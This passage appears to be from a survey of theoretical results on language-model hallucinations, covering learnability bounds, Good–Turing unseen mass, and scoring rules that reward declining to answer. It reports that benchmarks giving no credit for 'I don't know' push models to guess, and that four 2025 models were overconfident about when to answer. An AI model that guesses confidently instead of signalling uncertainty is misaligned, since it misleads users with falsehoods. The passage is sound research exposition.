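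Yet Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as we like. Their learner memorizes its training pairs and returns an empty string for any other question. If the training answers are acceptable and the training questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, the learner's error tends to zero on every fixed distribution as the training set grows.

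This is consistent with the infinite list of errors because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. With the halving probabilities used earlier, the questions after the twentieth have a total probability of less than one in a million. It is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the opponent changes the distribution as the sample grows, and with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, because on a fixed distribution the share of singletons tends to zero as the text gets longer.

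A single sample size can work for all distributions if we know how long the questions are likely to be, because there are only finitely many short strings. But that sample size is enormous. With an alphabet of 27 characters, and 99.5% of questions at most 20 characters long, the proof requires about 1.7 × 10^34 examples for an error below 1% with probability 99%. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about the answers, the number of examples any learner needs grows exponentially with question length. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the infinite list of errors. That is correct, but more data is no remedy unless real questions have patterns that a learner can use.

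### Declining to answer

A model can avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know" to every question it has not seen answered. In the birthday example, it would give this reply to 18.4% of questions. The theorem allows this because the training text never contains that reply, so δ is 18.4% and the lower bound falls to zero or below.

Including "I don't know" responses in the training text does not remove the difficulty. In the arbitrary-facts model, each question has a fixed rate of such responses, which does not depend on which facts the language model was trained on. A calibrated language model reproduces that rate, so it still answers some questions about people who did not appear in its training text.

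Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to match the distribution of text. They have a good argument that δ is small for these models. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a common factor would make the model fit the text better, so training should remove the mismatch. Later training, which rewards useful answers, has no such effect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training and less so after it.

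Suzuki and colleagues rule out "I don't know" as an escape in another way. In their two negative results, the opponent chooses which answers are acceptable and can leave that reply out. If it were always acceptable, a program that printed it every time would never be wrong.

Whether models learn to decline depends partly on how people score them. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess can never score worse than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the answer's probability of being correct is above t.

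In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with four leading models of 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often when the announced threshold was higher. Even so, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four were so overconfident about when to answer that they would have scored better by declining every question.

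### What declining saves in examples

In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) calculates how many examples a learner needs under this scoring when questions have two possible answers. Relative to a perfect score, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses K = 1/(1 − t) points. For the class of all labellings, the label of an unseen point is a fair coin toss, so a guess loses K/2 points on average. Declining is better only if K > 2, or equivalently t > 1/2. Jiang proves that up to t = 1/2, the option to decline gives no advantage for any class.

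When t is above 1/2, the smallest loss that a learner can guarantee for the class of all labellings, if it may decline to answer, equals the average unseen mass under the worst distribution. If it must always answer, the smallest guaranteed loss is K/2 times as large, which is a factor of 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9. With 1,001 yes-or-no facts and t = 0.9, keeping the average loss below 0.05 takes about 7,400 examples if the learner may decline and about 36,800 if it must always answer. For birthdays, a guess has an expected loss of K × 364/365, so declining gives a smaller expected loss when t exceeds 1/365.

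Declining replaces the loss from falsehoods with a smaller loss from unanswered questions, but only more examples reduce the unseen mass. For some classes, even this reduction in loss nearly disappears. Suppose the answer is almost always "no", but each unseen question has a 10% chance of being an exception. At t = 0.9, answering "no" has an average loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as declining. Jiang shows that for intervals, rectangles, and half-spaces in two or more dimensions, declining reduces the loss by at most a constant factor once the sample is large, however high the threshold.

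### From the model to real questions

If facts have no pattern, and a model produces answers about as often as its training text does, then its error is at least roughly the unseen mass. This result depends on both conditions, so it does not imply that every language model must state falsehoods.

Applying even the conditional result to a real model requires facts about its training text and its users' questions. Good–Turing estimation assumes independent draws, but web pages contain text copied from other pages. If somebody duplicated every page once, no fact would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, although the copies would add no new information. We also need to know whether users ask about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often than that, the error can be much higher than the estimate.

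Real answers may also be partly predictable. A version of the 2023 proof, restated in *Innovation* (2026), covers this case by letting an unseen statement's probability of being true differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. Applying this version to real facts would still require measuring that factor. The assumption does not apply to a model that can search the web, because the model has information beyond its training sample.

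The theorem also does not explain every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that their argument gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles, or about systematic facts such as sums. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, therefore need another explanation.
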